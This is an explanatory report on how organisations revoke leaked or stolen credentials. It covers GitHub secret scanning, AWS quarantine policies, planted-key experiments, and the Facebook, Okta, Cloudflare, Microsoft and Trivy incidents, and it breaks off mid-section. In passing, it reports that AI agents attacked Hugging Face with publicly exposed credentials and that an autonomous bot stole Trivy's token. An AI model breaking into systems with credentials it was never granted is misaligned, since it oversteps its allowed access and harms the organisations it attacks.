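Suppose an intruder breaks into an online shop's server, copies the private key and finds an administrator's password. The owner revokes the certificate and installs a new one. The intruder can no longer pose as the shop to people using Firefox, but the password still works, and the intruder may be able to copy the new key as well. Some authorities issue a certificate to anyone who can place a specified file on the website, so an intruder who still controls the server might even obtain a valid certificate of their own. The owner therefore has to remove the intruder before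 replacing the certificate.

Client certificates are different because they give access. An organisation can issue one to each device or program, and its servers check the certificate before they accept a connection. A thief who copies the private key can connect as that device or program. Revoking the certificate stops this, much as revoking an API key does.

When a thief uses a stolen certificate to connect to a server, the server has to learn of the revocation, which is usually easier to arrange than informing a browser. One organisation often controls both the servers and the authority that issued the certificates, so it does not have to wait for a browser maker to act. A thief connecting from outside cannot normally block the check, because it takes place within the organisation's network. If the check fails for some other reason, the organisation can choose to refuse connections, since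 it would both suffer the outage and benefit from the security.

*Atlas* (2026), a research prototype for internet-connected devices from different manufacturers, uses this arrangement. A central service publishes a compressed list of revoked device certificates for each manufacturer. Servers and gateways (which link the devices to the wider network) store the lists and check them whenever a device connects. If its certificate is listed, they end the connection without querying the authority.

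The new lifetime limits do not cover certificates that an organisation issues from its own private authority for internal use. A stolen client certificate that nobody revokes could work for years unless the organisation sets a short lifetime itself.

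## How quickly does automated scanning disable leaked keys?

In the fastest tests, a leaked cloud key lost its most dangerous permissions within about a minute. This works only if someone scans the place where the key leaked, the key has a recognisable format, and the issuer acts on the report. Many leaked keys don't meet all three conditions, and some keep working for years.

Most such leaks are accidents. A program needs an API key to use an outside service, such as a payment processor, and the easiest place to keep the key is in the program's own code. If a programmer then publishes the code, anyone can copy the key. In a study published in 2019, researchers at North Carolina State University scanned about 13 per cent of the public repositories (project folders with their full history) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. According to the security firm Sophos, they found keys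 in more than 100,000 repositories, and thousands of new keys appeared every day.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new credentials in code published on GitHub in 2025, 34 per cent more than in 2024. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it benefits from alarming figures.

### How a leaked key reaches its issuer

GitHub runs secret scanning, an automated search for exposed credentials, on all public repositories. Companies in its partner programme supply a pattern for recognising their keys. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* advises them to start every key with a distinctive prefix and to include a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest of the key. A scanner can then discard random strings that only resemble a key.

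When a string matches the payment service's pattern, GitHub sends the company the key, its type and usually the web address where it appeared. GitHub signs the message so the company can check that the report is genuine. GitLab, a rival site, sends issuers a similar signed notice, according to its *Automatic response to leaked secrets*.

The company still has to find out whether the key works, which it can do by checking its own records. Outsiders can check by making a harmless request with the key. For example, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues tested AWS keys with a request that returns only the account's identifier (*Keys on Doormats*, 2026). GitHub also offers its users validity checks, which it runs by sending the key to the issuer (*Secret scanning adds webhook support for validity checks*, 2024).

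The issuer then decides, depending on the risk, whether to revoke the key, issue a new one or just contact the owner, according to GitHub's *About secret scanning*. GitHub recommends treating every reported key as compromised but does not require any particular response. Unkey, which manages API keys for other companies, has one of the stricter policies. It automatically invalidates a leaked "root" key and tells the owner to make another, according to its *GitHub secret scanning*. It did not yet do this for the keys its customers issue to their own users.

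Anyone who finds a token issued by GitHub can have it revoked. *Credential revocation API to revoke exposed PATs is now generally available* (GitHub, 2025) describes an interface where people can submit tokens without logging in. GitHub automatically revokes each valid token and emails its owner. It allows 60 of these submissions an hour, each with up to 1,000 tokens, so a researcher could have 60,000 tokens revoked in an hour. In March 2026, GitHub extended the interface to tokens that applications hold on a user's behalf, including refresh tokens (GitHub, 2026).

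GitHub's *Revocation* says the interface is intended for credentials that the caller does not own. The caller has to submit the token itself, so they cannot revoke a token they have not seen.

### Blocking the leak in advance

GitHub also tries to stop keys from becoming public. Its "push protection" feature checks code as a programmer uploads it and rejects the upload if it contains a known type of key. According to GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026), push protection applies by default to repositories with secret scanning, including free public ones.

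Push protection covers only the key types on GitHub's list, and new services take time to be added. GitGuardian found 113,000 keys for the AI company DeepSeek in code published in 2025 and cites them as an example of this delay.

Programmers can also turn push protection off. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did so and published administrator keys for three accounts on AWS GovCloud, the part of AWS intended for government use. The repository was created in November 2025, and the keys still worked in May 2026. KrebsOnSecurity does not explain why automatic reporting had failed to disable them.

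### How AWS restricts a leaked key

AWS responds to a leaked key by attaching a "quarantine policy" to the key's user, which may be a person or a program, rather than by revoking the key. The policy lists actions that AWS will refuse even if the account's owner has allowed them.

The current version, published by AWS (2024) and last edited in March 2026, blocks about 100 kinds of action. A thief can no longer use the key to start new servers or run AI models, both of which can be expensive for the owner. The policy also blocks the creation of new users, keys and passwords, which a thief could use to keep access after losing the original key. It blocks reading, listing and deleting files in S3, AWS's main storage service. The user cannot detach the policy, so a thief can't lift the quarantine with the same key.

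The policy blocks only the actions it lists, so a thief can still do anything else the owner had allowed the key to do. For example, it lists no actions in AWS's database services, so a thief with a broadly permissioned key could still read a customer database. It also doesn't stop the thief from shutting down servers.

AWS says the policy is meant to limit fraudulent charges "while not impacting the existing resources", which is probably why it leaves the key active. An online shop's payment system might depend on the leaked key, and deleting it would take the shop offline without warning. A quarantine gives the owner time to rotate the key first.

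AWS has since accepted more disruption to customers when it restricts a leaked key. The version of its policy in use in 2023, reproduced in full in Hercz's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*, blocked about 60 kinds of action but did not block reading stored files. The current version does, so a shop that uses the leaked key to fetch its product photos from S3 would be unable to load them until someone replaced the key.

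AWS also emails the owner, asking them to replace and delete the key and to look for unauthorised activity. In its email to Hercz, AWS said the owner had to confirm these steps to restore full access and avoid suspension of the account.

### Tests with planted keys

Several researchers have deliberately published working AWS keys with few permissions and recorded what happened. Hercz put one on GitHub in March 2023. AWS quarantined it after 67 seconds, and the first stranger tried to use it 13 seconds later. Hercz shows the log of only one request, which failed because he had given the key almost no permissions. He thought the quarantine had not yet taken full effect, but the timing may have made no difference, because the 2023 quarantine policy did not forbid that request.

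On GitLab, by contrast, ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (April 2024) reported that a key in a public repository went a week without a quarantine, a warning or any sign of a thief. GitLab's scanning was off by default, and automatic reporting to issuers required its most expensive subscription. After the author turned both on and published a key again, AWS quarantined it in 22 seconds.

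Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes the largest and most recent of these tests. A company that was about to sell monitoring software put AWS keys in 75 private GitHub repositories and made each repository public for between one minute and 12 hours. Outsiders first used a key after 6 minutes, but AWS took between 4.5 and 9 hours to apply the quarantine.

That is hundreds of times slower than in 2023, and Codatus does not explain the difference. Hercz uploaded a new file to a public repository, whereas Codatus made existing repositories public, which GitHub may take longer to scan. Despite the delay, AWS quarantined even the keys that had been public for only a minute.

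Three other tests measured how soon outsiders used a key. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) covers one by the firm Clutch Security, and ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* gives the fastest times from another by Cybenari. In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Cabra describes a test by his employer, Entro. Strangers checked which AI models the keys could use, then tried hundreds of times to run them. In the table, PyPI and npm are sites for sharing software packages, and Docker Hub is a site for sharing packaged applications.

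| Test | Where the keys were | First use by an outsider | Time until AWS restricted the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hercz, 2023 | GitHub | 80 seconds | 67 seconds |
| ramimac.me, 2024 | GitLab, scanning off | None in a week | Not restricted in a week |
| ramimac.me, 2024 | GitLab, scanning on | None reported | 22 seconds |
| Clutch Security, 2024 | GitHub and Docker Hub | A few minutes | – |
| Clutch Security, 2024 | PyPI and some other sites | Several hours | – |
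| Cybenari | npm, PyPI and GitHub | Under 1 minute to just over 2 | – |
| Cybenari | Pastebin, a site for sharing text | 50 minutes | – |
| Cybenari | A web server | 47 hours | – |
| Cybenari | Docker Hub | 6.9 days | – |
| Entro | GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit | 9 minutes at the fastest, 17 on average | – |
| Codatus, 2026 | GitHub repositories made public | 6 minutes | 4.5 to 9 hours |

The two results for Docker Hub, a few minutes and nearly a week, show how much these times depend on the test. GitHub is consistently fast, partly because it publishes a live feed of public activity that anyone can watch for keys. According to ramimac.me, GitHub delays the feed slightly to give its own scanner a head start.

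The first use of a leaked key is not always misuse. Outsiders used Codatus's keys 139 times, and 126 of those uses came from one operation that only checked whether the keys worked. Another 8 came from someone running an open-source scanner, and 5 from someone who looked at what the account contained. Outsiders used at most 42 of the 75 keys. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news site, also planted keys on GitHub and found that nearly all the attempts to use them came from a single company.

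A collector who checks a key can still use or sell it later, and making the repository private does not prevent this once the key has been copied. In the Codatus test, 38 of the 139 uses came after the repository was private again.

### How many leaked keys still work?

GitGuardian retested credentials from public GitHub that had passed a validity check in 2022, and says that 64 per cent still worked in January 2026. A year earlier the figure was nearly 70 per cent. GitGuardian's report does not give the number of credentials tested.

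The 64 per cent figure applies only to leaked keys that GitGuardian had tested and found valid, although one of the report's headings omits this condition. Keys that issuers revoked before GitGuardian could test them were excluded, so the figure describes leaks that automatic revocation had already missed. It also excludes credentials that GitGuardian cannot test.

Credentials that leaked more recently are more likely to still work. GitGuardian reports on its website that 66 per cent of the credentials it found in 2023 still worked, compared with 70 per cent for 2024 and 77 per cent for 2025. Owners or issuers had therefore disabled about 23 per cent of the 2025 group and only 36 per cent of the 2022 group. A key that still works after a year will probably still work a year later. The share of 2022 credentials that still worked fell from about 70 to 64 per cent in a year, and at that rate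 half of the remaining ones would still work after nearly eight more years.

Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports an even higher figure for AWS. The company, which also sells scanning tools, retested 10,616 leaked keys in August 2026 and found that 88 per cent still worked. The median working key was five years old. Of the working keys, 768 gave full control of a company's AWS account, and 526 of these were root keys, which belong to the account itself. AWS attaches its quarantine to users, groups and roles within an account, so the quarantine apparently cannot restrict root keys.

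The security firm MIND (2026) adds that 929 users whose keys still worked were already under AWS's quarantine. AWS had found each leak, restricted the key and warned the owner, but the owner had not disabled the key. eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* points out that these findings do not prove thieves were using the keys.

Demir and colleagues found a much lower share of working AWS keys because they counted differently. They searched the home pages of about 10 million popular websites in September 2025 and tested every string that looked like a complete key for one of 14 services. Of the 1,515 apparent AWS keys, 283 worked, or 19 per cent. The researchers believe that most of the others were real keys that someone had already revoked or replaced. Of the apparent keys for the payment company Stripe, 42 per cent worked.

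Issuers and owners may therefore be disabling many leaked keys, even if a high share of the keys in old, confirmed leaks still work. Those working keys endanger their owners because anyone can use them. According to GitGuardian (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts.

### What scanning misses

Passwords and private keys have no distinctive format, so a scanner has to guess from the surrounding text whether a random string is a credential. Even if it guesses correctly, it often can't identify which company or server accepts the credential, so it has nobody to notify. GitGuardian puts about 45 per cent of the credentials it found in this "generic" category. It also reports that only 4.5 per cent of the leaked private keys Ferry and colleagues studied matched a website certificate.

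For private repositories, if the owner has turned on scanning, GitHub instead alerts the repository's administrators and the person who uploaded the key, and leaves them to deal with it. This respects the owner's privacy, but private code contains more credentials than public code. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32 per cent of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 6 per cent of public ones. An intruder who gets into a company's private code can collect any credentials stored there.

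People also paste keys into chat messages and support tickets, especially when trying to fix something urgently. In 2025, 28 per cent of the incidents that GitGuardian recorded inside organisations involved only chat, ticketing and similar tools. It rated 57 per cent of these as critical, compared with 44 per cent of those found only in code.

Some keys become public without appearing in a public repository. Demir and colleagues found 84 per cent of exposed credentials in JavaScript, the code that a website sends to visitors' browsers. Of these, 62 per cent were in files that software had assembled just before the site went live. That software can copy a key from a private settings file into the website, so a scan of the source code would not find it. One such key belonged to a bank that regulators consider critical to the world's financial system.

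GitHub's reports to issuers cover public material on GitHub and public npm packages. Other sites have their own arrangements or none. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) reports 199 working credentials in applications shared on Docker Hub, 81 of them for AI services. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, was the largest source of the keys in Truffle Security's study, according to MIND.

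GitHub also cannot report a key to an issuer that has not joined its programme. GitGuardian has found keys from more than 1,270 providers in code, and new providers appear constantly.

Thieves often steal keys directly from computers. GitGuardian examined data from one attack in which malicious software had collected 33,185 different credentials from 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of the credentials still worked. If a thief keeps such a collection private, scanners can't find it, so the owner has to notice the intrusion or the unusual use of a key.

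### Revoking automatically or only warning the owner

An automatic response removes nearly all of the decision time from the exposure window, leaving the time needed to find the key and apply the change. In Hercz's test, this took about a minute. If the issuer only sends a warning, someone has to read it, believe it, work out what the key is for and replace it.

Demir and colleagues measured how often this happens. They emailed the owners of exposed keys to suggest removing and revoking the keys, and sent a reminder after a week. At least one email reached 71 per cent of the affected parties. The researchers then looked for the keys on the websites every day and tested whether they still worked.

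| | At the start | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures still on websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

(The two rows start from different totals, probably because three services blocked the researchers' tests.)

Warnings helped. Owners removed half of the exposures in two weeks, whereas only about 10 per cent had disappeared in the first month without a warning. But only 26 per cent of the working keys stopped working in those two weeks. If an owner deletes a key from a web page without revoking it, anyone who has already copied it or finds an archived copy of the page can still use it. After nearly six months, 56 per cent of the keys still worked, and many had reappeared on websites, probably by accident.

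If the issuers had revoked all 1,175 keys on the day of the first email, the keys would have stopped working immediately. That is the best case for automatic revocation, since the researchers had already confirmed that every key worked. Revocation would also have broken any website that still depended on one of the keys. No study has randomly assigned leaked keys to revocation or a warning, so the size of the benefit in practice is uncertain.

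Owners' responses also varied by service. They revoked 55 per cent of the AWS keys within two weeks, but only one key each for the messaging service Telegram and the link-shortening service Bitly. Some may have thought that the key gave access to nothing important, or that removing it was enough. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* examined 22,000 working credentials on the code-sharing sites GitLab and Bitbucket. It found that most developers who tried to fix a leak had overwritten the file, deleted the repository or rewritten its history, none of which disables a key.

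GitGuardian gives a more practical reason why owners don't replace leaked keys. The same key may be in several programs and automated build systems and may also be held by outside suppliers, and its owner may have no list of them. Replacing the key could cause an immediate outage, so the owner may prefer to risk a theft that may never happen.

Warnings also fail when they reach only the person who made the mistake. GitGuardian automatically alerts people who publish credentials, and sent 2.5 million such emails in 2025. The CISA contractor did not respond to its alerts, so a GitGuardian researcher contacted KrebsOnSecurity. The repository went offline shortly after KrebsOnSecurity and another security firm notified CISA, but the AWS keys kept working for another 48 hours.

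## What do token resets achieve after a breach at an identity provider?

A token reset cuts off a thief who relies on stolen tokens, provided the company cancels all of them. Facebook says it did this in 2018 within three days of discovering a theft. Okta, an identity provider, missed some stolen tokens on its first attempt in 2023, and an intruder attacked one of its customers before its second attempt. That same year, Microsoft faced an intruder who could make new tokens, so it also had to revoke a signing key.

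### Why one breach exposes many organisations

An employee who logs in through Okta can open many of their employer's applications, so a thief with that employee's session token may be able to open them too. A thief who finds a store of such tokens can get into applications at many companies at once.

Tokens also end up in systems that were not designed to store them. Okta (2023) explains that its support staff ask customers to upload a HAR file, a recording of browser activity that helps staff reproduce a fault and can include session tokens. The 2023 breach did not affect Okta's login service, which runs separately from its support system, but the intruder could still get working tokens for the login service from the uploaded files.

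Because an identity provider issues tokens for thousands of organisations, it can cancel them from one place after a breach, without waiting for each organisation to read a warning and act on it.

### Why changing the password is not enough

A token shows that someone has already logged in, so a service that receives one does not ask for the password again. After thieves stole tokens from Facebook in 2018, the company reset them. Facebook said users did not need to change their passwords, according to DW's *Facebook security breach affects 50 million users* (2018).

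According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, an intruder used a forged token to read the personal email of Don Bacon, a US congressman. The first message Bacon noticed from Microsoft suggested a password change. He made the change, but the intruder had never needed his password. Microsoft ended the access by rejecting the forged tokens in its own systems.

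Suppose a thief copies the refresh token that an employee's calendar program uses. If the identity provider does not cancel refresh tokens when a password changes, the thief can keep exchanging the stolen token for new access tokens even after the employee changes their password. Even revoking the refresh token may leave existing access tokens and application sessions working.

Services that accept OAuth tokens can still detect when one has been revoked. Some check each token with the issuer, and some of Microsoft's own services receive notices through its Continuous Access Evaluation system.

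The Shared Signals Framework is meant to carry security warnings between companies. An identity provider could use it to warn a payroll application that a session may be stolen, and the application could then end its own session with that user. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies adopt the framework. The board notes that outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins cannot check each token against that company's database, so they need a warning, which helps only if they act on it.

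### Facebook cancelled more tokens than thieves had used

On 25 September 2018, Facebook discovered that attackers had used three bugs together to steal users' access tokens. The bugs involved "View As", a feature that shows users how their profile looks to someone else. Three days later, the company announced in its *Security Update* (2018) that it had fixed the vulnerability and reset the tokens of almost 50 million accounts it knew were affected.

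Facebook reset the tokens of another 40 million accounts that someone had looked up through View As in the previous year, which it called a precaution. It turned the feature off during a security review and did not restore it until the following May, so an undiscovered bug in View As could not have given the attackers new tokens in the meantime.

Facebook later determined that the attackers had used tokens to reach information from about 30 million accounts. It had reset tokens for about 90 million. Most of the other 60 million users had to log in again with no identifiable benefit, but Facebook could not have known in September which users those were.

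Rosen (2018), in *Facebook Login Update*, says that the reset also made users log back in to any app that used Facebook Login, Facebook's service for opening accounts with other companies. A reset logs users out of an app that goes back to Facebook for a token, but not necessarily out of one that keeps its own session. It also cannot show whether a thief entered an app before the reset, so Facebook had to analyse its logs of third-party apps to investigate.

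Facebook reported the attack to law enforcement but named no culprit in its announcement. It chose the 90 million accounts by their exposure to the bug, so it did not need to know who the attacker was. The evidence that the reset worked comes from Facebook itself, but it is plausible because Facebook both issued the tokens and ran the main service that accepted them.

### Okta missed some of the stolen tokens

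Okta took much longer, mainly because it was slow to find out that the tokens had come from its own support system. The company's account, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), reports that an intruder had access to support files from 28 September to 17 October 2023 and opened files belonging to 134 customers. Some were browser recordings containing session tokens, which the intruder used to take over sessions at five customers.

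The intruder got in with the username and password of a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. An Okta employee had saved these details to a personal Google account while using a work laptop. Okta thinks someone probably then compromised the Google account or one of the employee's own devices.

1Password, which makes a password manager, reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, a day after the intrusion began. Okta suspected that malware or phishing at 1Password was the cause. BeyondTrust, a security company, made a similar report on 2 October, and a third customer followed on 12 October.

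Okta searched its logs for 14 days without noticing the downloads because it was looking for the event that the support system recorded when someone opened a file from a support case. The intruder had gone straight to the list of files, which the system recorded as a different kind of event. On 13 October, BeyondTrust gave Okta a network address that the intruder had used, and by 16 October Okta had traced it to the service account.

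On 17 October Okta disabled the account, ended its sessions, identified the files that the intruder had opened and revoked the tokens inside them. The next day it discovered that its logs were missing the intruder's final hours of access. A new search found more files, and on 19 October Okta revoked the tokens in those too.

An intruder attacked Cloudflare on 18 October, between the two rounds of revocation. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reports that the session token came from a support ticket created by a Cloudflare employee, and that the session had administrator rights. The intruder compromised two employees' Okta accounts before Cloudflare's security staff contained the attack. The token was probably in one of the files that Okta had missed, since Okta identified Cloudflare as a target only on 19 October. Cloudflare noticed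 the attack more than 24 hours before Okta told it about the breach.

Zaman and colleagues criticised Okta for not acting on BeyondTrust's report of 2 October. In theory, Okta could have revoked every session token in every recent support recording that day, without knowing which files the intruder had opened. Many customers would have had to log in again unnecessarily, as most of the 90 million Facebook users did. But Facebook knew the fault was in its own software, whereas Okta still thought its customers might be the source. A company can do a broad reset without knowing exactly what was stolen, but it must first suspect the right system.

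Okta later added a feature that makes administrators log in again if their session moves to a different network. A thief who copies a session token from a support file and uses it on a different network should therefore fail, even if nobody has detected the theft or revoked the token. Okta offered the feature to customers as an early release that they could turn on.

### Cloudflare left four credentials unrotated

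Okta could cancel the session tokens it had issued, but the intruder had also obtained credentials for other systems at Cloudflare, and Cloudflare had to replace those credentials itself. Okta says in CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach* that it told customers on 19 October to rotate their credentials.

Cloudflare intended to rotate all the leaked credentials. In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas admit that it missed one service token and three service accounts out of thousands, because staff wrongly believed they were unused. If there were at least 2,000 credentials, the four it missed were at most 0.2 per cent of the total.

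The missed token, for a service called Moveworks, gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software, which held the company's internal wiki and bug database. One of the three accounts, for an application called Smartsheet, had administrator rights over the bug database. Another gave access to source code. The third gave access to an AWS environment that held no customer data and was not connected to Cloudflare's global network.

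The belief that the credentials were unused should have been a reason to revoke them. Revoking an unused credential breaks nothing, and if something does depend on it, the owner will learn that from the resulting fault.

The intruder began testing the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the date Cloudflare gives for the Okta compromise. Cloudflare could have spent three weeks rotating credentials and still finished in time, if it had rotated all the stolen ones. The intruder failed to log in to Cloudflare's Okta system and customer dashboard, but reached the wiki and bug database the next day.

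The intruder searched there for information about remote access, passwords and the design of Cloudflare's network. By Cloudflare's count, the intruder opened 202 of about 194,000 wiki pages and 36 of about two million bug tickets. Some of those tickets were about credential rotation and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

On 16 November the intruder used the Smartsheet account to create a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's, which would preserve access if Cloudflare removed the Smartsheet account. On 22 November the intruder installed remote-control software on the Atlassian server. Over the following day they viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to that server.

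An automatic alert reached Cloudflare's security staff on 23 November at 16:00 UTC, two minutes after the intruder had given the Smartsheet account further rights. The rest of the response shows how little revoking the stolen account achieved by then:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 November, 16:35 | Cloudflare disabled the stolen Smartsheet account |
| 23 November, 17:23 | Cloudflare found and disabled the user that the intruder had created |
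| 23 November, 21:31 | Cloudflare blocked the intruder's known network addresses |
| 24 November, 10:44 | Last known activity by the intruder |
| 24 November, 11:59 | Cloudflare removed the remote-control software |

The intruder stayed active for about 18 hours after Cloudflare disabled the stolen account. Revoking the stolen credentials on 15 November would probably have been enough to shut the intruder out, but a week later the intruder no longer depended on them.

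Cloudflare then rotated every credential in its production systems, more than 5,000. It also deleted the browser recordings that staff had uploaded to the wiki, because they might have contained tokens. CrowdStrike, a security firm hired by Cloudflare, investigated independently and found no later activity. Prince and colleagues believe the intruder worked for a state but do not name one, and Cloudflare did not need to know which state it was to carry out the clean-up.

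### Microsoft's intruder could sign new tokens

Okta had issued all the session tokens it needed to cancel, so it could find them once it knew which files to search. In June 2023, Microsoft had no list of tokens to cancel, because an intruder was making tokens without using the company's login system.

Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) reports that the intruder had obtained one of the company's signing keys. Cancelling a forged token would have achieved little because the intruder could sign another. The services that accepted the tokens therefore had to stop trusting the key.

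The stolen key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced these keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them that year after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no system to alert staff that an old key was still active.

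A consumer key should not have given access to organisations' email. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the failure to 2018, when the company began publishing the public keys for consumer and organisational accounts in one place. Microsoft's shared code checked a token's signature but not whether the key was the right kind for the account. The email developers assumed that it checked both, so someone with the consumer key could open almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

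#### Microsoft knew the intruder before it knew the credential

The US State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023 and told Microsoft the next day. It could do so because it paid for a premium licence that included detailed logs of mailbox access, which few other victims had, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual entries.

Microsoft's initial investigation linked the activity to Storm-0558, its name for a hacking group based in China, from the group's known methods and servers. Microsoft still did not know what to revoke, and its investigators at first assumed that the group had stolen genuine tokens from users' devices. On Microsoft's advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its own investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. Microsoft did not discover until 26 June that the tokens were signed with the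 2016 key and had not come from its login system.

Microsoft never found out how the group had obtained the key. It considered 46 explanations, and in September 2023 announced that the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a signing system crashed. In March 2024 it corrected this, saying it had found no such file containing the key. Microsoft could still revoke the key because it knew which key had been stolen.

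Microsoft did not know how the group had stolen the key, so a replacement could have leaked in the same way. The group might also have copied other keys. Microsoft therefore withdrew every consumer signing key that had been valid at the time and issued new ones from a more isolated system.

#### Withdrawing the key took several steps

| Date in 2023 | What Microsoft stopped | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
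| 26 June | A way of renewing tokens in web email | A design flaw let the intruder exchange one token for another |
| 27 June | Tokens signed with the stolen key in web email | This ended the intruder's access to organisations' email |
| 29 June | All consumer signing keys valid during the intrusion | The intruder could no longer use the stolen key to forge tokens |
| 3 July | Use of the stolen key for all affected consumer accounts | Tokens made earlier could otherwise still have worked |

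These dates come from Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board says in one place that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, but it also says Microsoft discovered the key's misuse on 26 June, so the later dates are more likely to be right.

Microsoft also had to clear stored data from other systems that had already accepted credentials derived from the key. A service may store the result of a token check to save time, so it can keep allowing access after the key has been removed from the published list.

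The intruder's behaviour is the best evidence that the withdrawal worked. Microsoft saw the group try and fail to make new tokens with the withdrawn key. The group also sent phishing messages to try to regain access to the same mailboxes, which would have made little sense if the key had still worked. By then no Microsoft system was signing with that key, so every token signed with it came from the intruder. Microsoft used this to work out which accounts the group had reached.

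*Storm-0558 Update*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, argues that the group could have used the key to forge tokens for many applications besides Microsoft's own email, including some run by Microsoft's customers. Microsoft told the board that it had found misuse only of Exchange Online in its logs. Microsoft (2023) also told customers that they were in no immediate danger because it had already invalidated the key, and it released improved checking code for them to install at their next maintenance. That reassurance holds for applications that fetch Microsoft's current list of keys, but an application that relied on an old copy could have kept accepting forged tokens until someone updated it.

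#### Making a stolen signing key less useful

The Cyber Safety Review Board compared Microsoft's system with those of its competitors and found that Microsoft lacked several of their protections. Google, for example, records as many of its tokens as possible in a database when it issues them. A forged token has no entry there, so Google can reject it even if its signature is valid. An attacker would have to get into the database as well as steal the signing key.

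AWS avoids bearer tokens for many requests. Each user or program signs every request separately, and the signature authorises only that action. Someone who copies a signed request can repeat it but cannot turn it into a different one. The board also recommended using separate signing keys for different customers, so that one stolen key would not open accounts everywhere. It recommended replacing keys automatically too, for example every month.

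Routine replacement would have been enough in this case. If Microsoft had retired the 2016 key on schedule, it would have become useless more than two years before its first known misuse in May 2023.

### What separated complete resets from incomplete ones

| | Stolen access | From first warning to cut-off | What the company knew of the culprit | Did access end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Access tokens for almost 50 million accounts | At most 3 days after discovery | Named nobody | Yes, according to Facebook |
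| Okta, 2023 | Session tokens in support files | 20 days | A network address | Yes for Okta's own tokens, at the second attempt |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | One token and three service accounts | 37 days | Suspected a state | Yes, after it removed the access the intruder had added |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A signing key | 17 days | Identified the group early | Yes, after several steps |

Knowing the culprit made little difference to these results. Facebook named nobody and was the fastest, while Microsoft identified the group early and still needed ten days to find the stolen key. The network address that BeyondTrust gave Okta helped a great deal, but Okta used it to search its logs and never had to learn who was behind it. Four cases are too few to establish a rule. Only the Microsoft intrusion had a detailed public investigation by an outside body, and most of the evidence on the other three comes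 from companies describing their own mistakes.

A reset is complete when it revokes every stolen credential. The company rarely knows exactly which ones were stolen, so it can either improve its list or revoke more than the list contains. Facebook reset tokens for 40 million accounts beyond those it knew were affected, and Microsoft revoked all its active consumer keys. Okta and Cloudflare tried to revoke only the exposed credentials, but both worked from incomplete lists. Okta was missing logs, and Cloudflare left out credentials it wrongly believed were unused.

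The company also has to remove anything the intruder could use to regain access after individual tokens are revoked. Microsoft had to revoke the signing key and fix the renewal flaw, and Cloudflare had to remove the user account and software that the intruder had added.

The effect of a reset also depends on who controls the systems that accept the credentials. Facebook and Microsoft ran the main services that the thieves were using, so they could make those services reject the tokens. Okta could do the same for its own sessions, but the other credentials that leaked from its support system worked at services it did not run. It could only advise customers to replace those credentials, and Cloudflare missed some, which was enough to let the intruder back in.

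### Data already copied

Even a complete token reset cannot recover data the thief has already copied. By the time Microsoft blocked the signing key, Storm-0558 had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Once Microsoft had revoked the key, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre turned from stopping the intrusion to working out what the group had taken. Okta disclosed in *October Customer Support Security Incident* that its intruder had downloaded a report of names and email addresses, and no change to Okta's tokens could affect that copy.

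Credentials are an exception among copied data because their owner can make them worthless. Cloudflare could not tell whether the intruder had taken the 76 code repositories out of its network, so it assumed the intruder had. It searched the repositories for passwords and keys and replaced all it found, including those that were strongly encrypted.

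## Why do intruders sometimes keep access after credentials are replaced?

Intruders keep access after credentials are replaced if they still hold one that works or can get the new ones. The owner may have overlooked a stolen credential, or the intruder may have copied a replacement during the rotation. Some intruders create their own keys and accounts. Others come back through the flaw they first used, or leave software on a machine to read each new credential as it arrives.

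Aqua Security, which makes the popular security program Trivy, announced a theft on 1 March 2026 and replaced its credentials, but on 19 March an intruder used credentials that still worked to put malicious code into Trivy. Even a partial rotation takes some access away, so Robert (2026), who followed the case on his technical blog, goes too far in arguing that a botched rotation is worse than none. He points out that people believed for 18 days that Aqua had contained the attack, but that harm came from treating the rotation as complete.

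### How Aqua lost control of Trivy twice

Trivy checks software for known security flaws, and many companies run it automatically whenever they build a new version of a product. Aqua develops it on GitHub, where automated tasks build and publish each release. Many of these tasks relied on a service account called aqua-bot. In *20 Days Later*, Proulx (2026) counted at least 33 tasks that used one of the account's tokens, and concluded that the token could probably change projects across Aqua's open-source collection.

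On 27 February an outsider exploited a misconfiguration in this automation and copied the token. The Hacker News' *Trivy Security Scanner GitHub Actions Breached* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous bot, hackerbot-claw, whereas Proulx traces it to another GitHub account and says the bot used the token a day later. Aqua could cancel the token without knowing who had stolen it.

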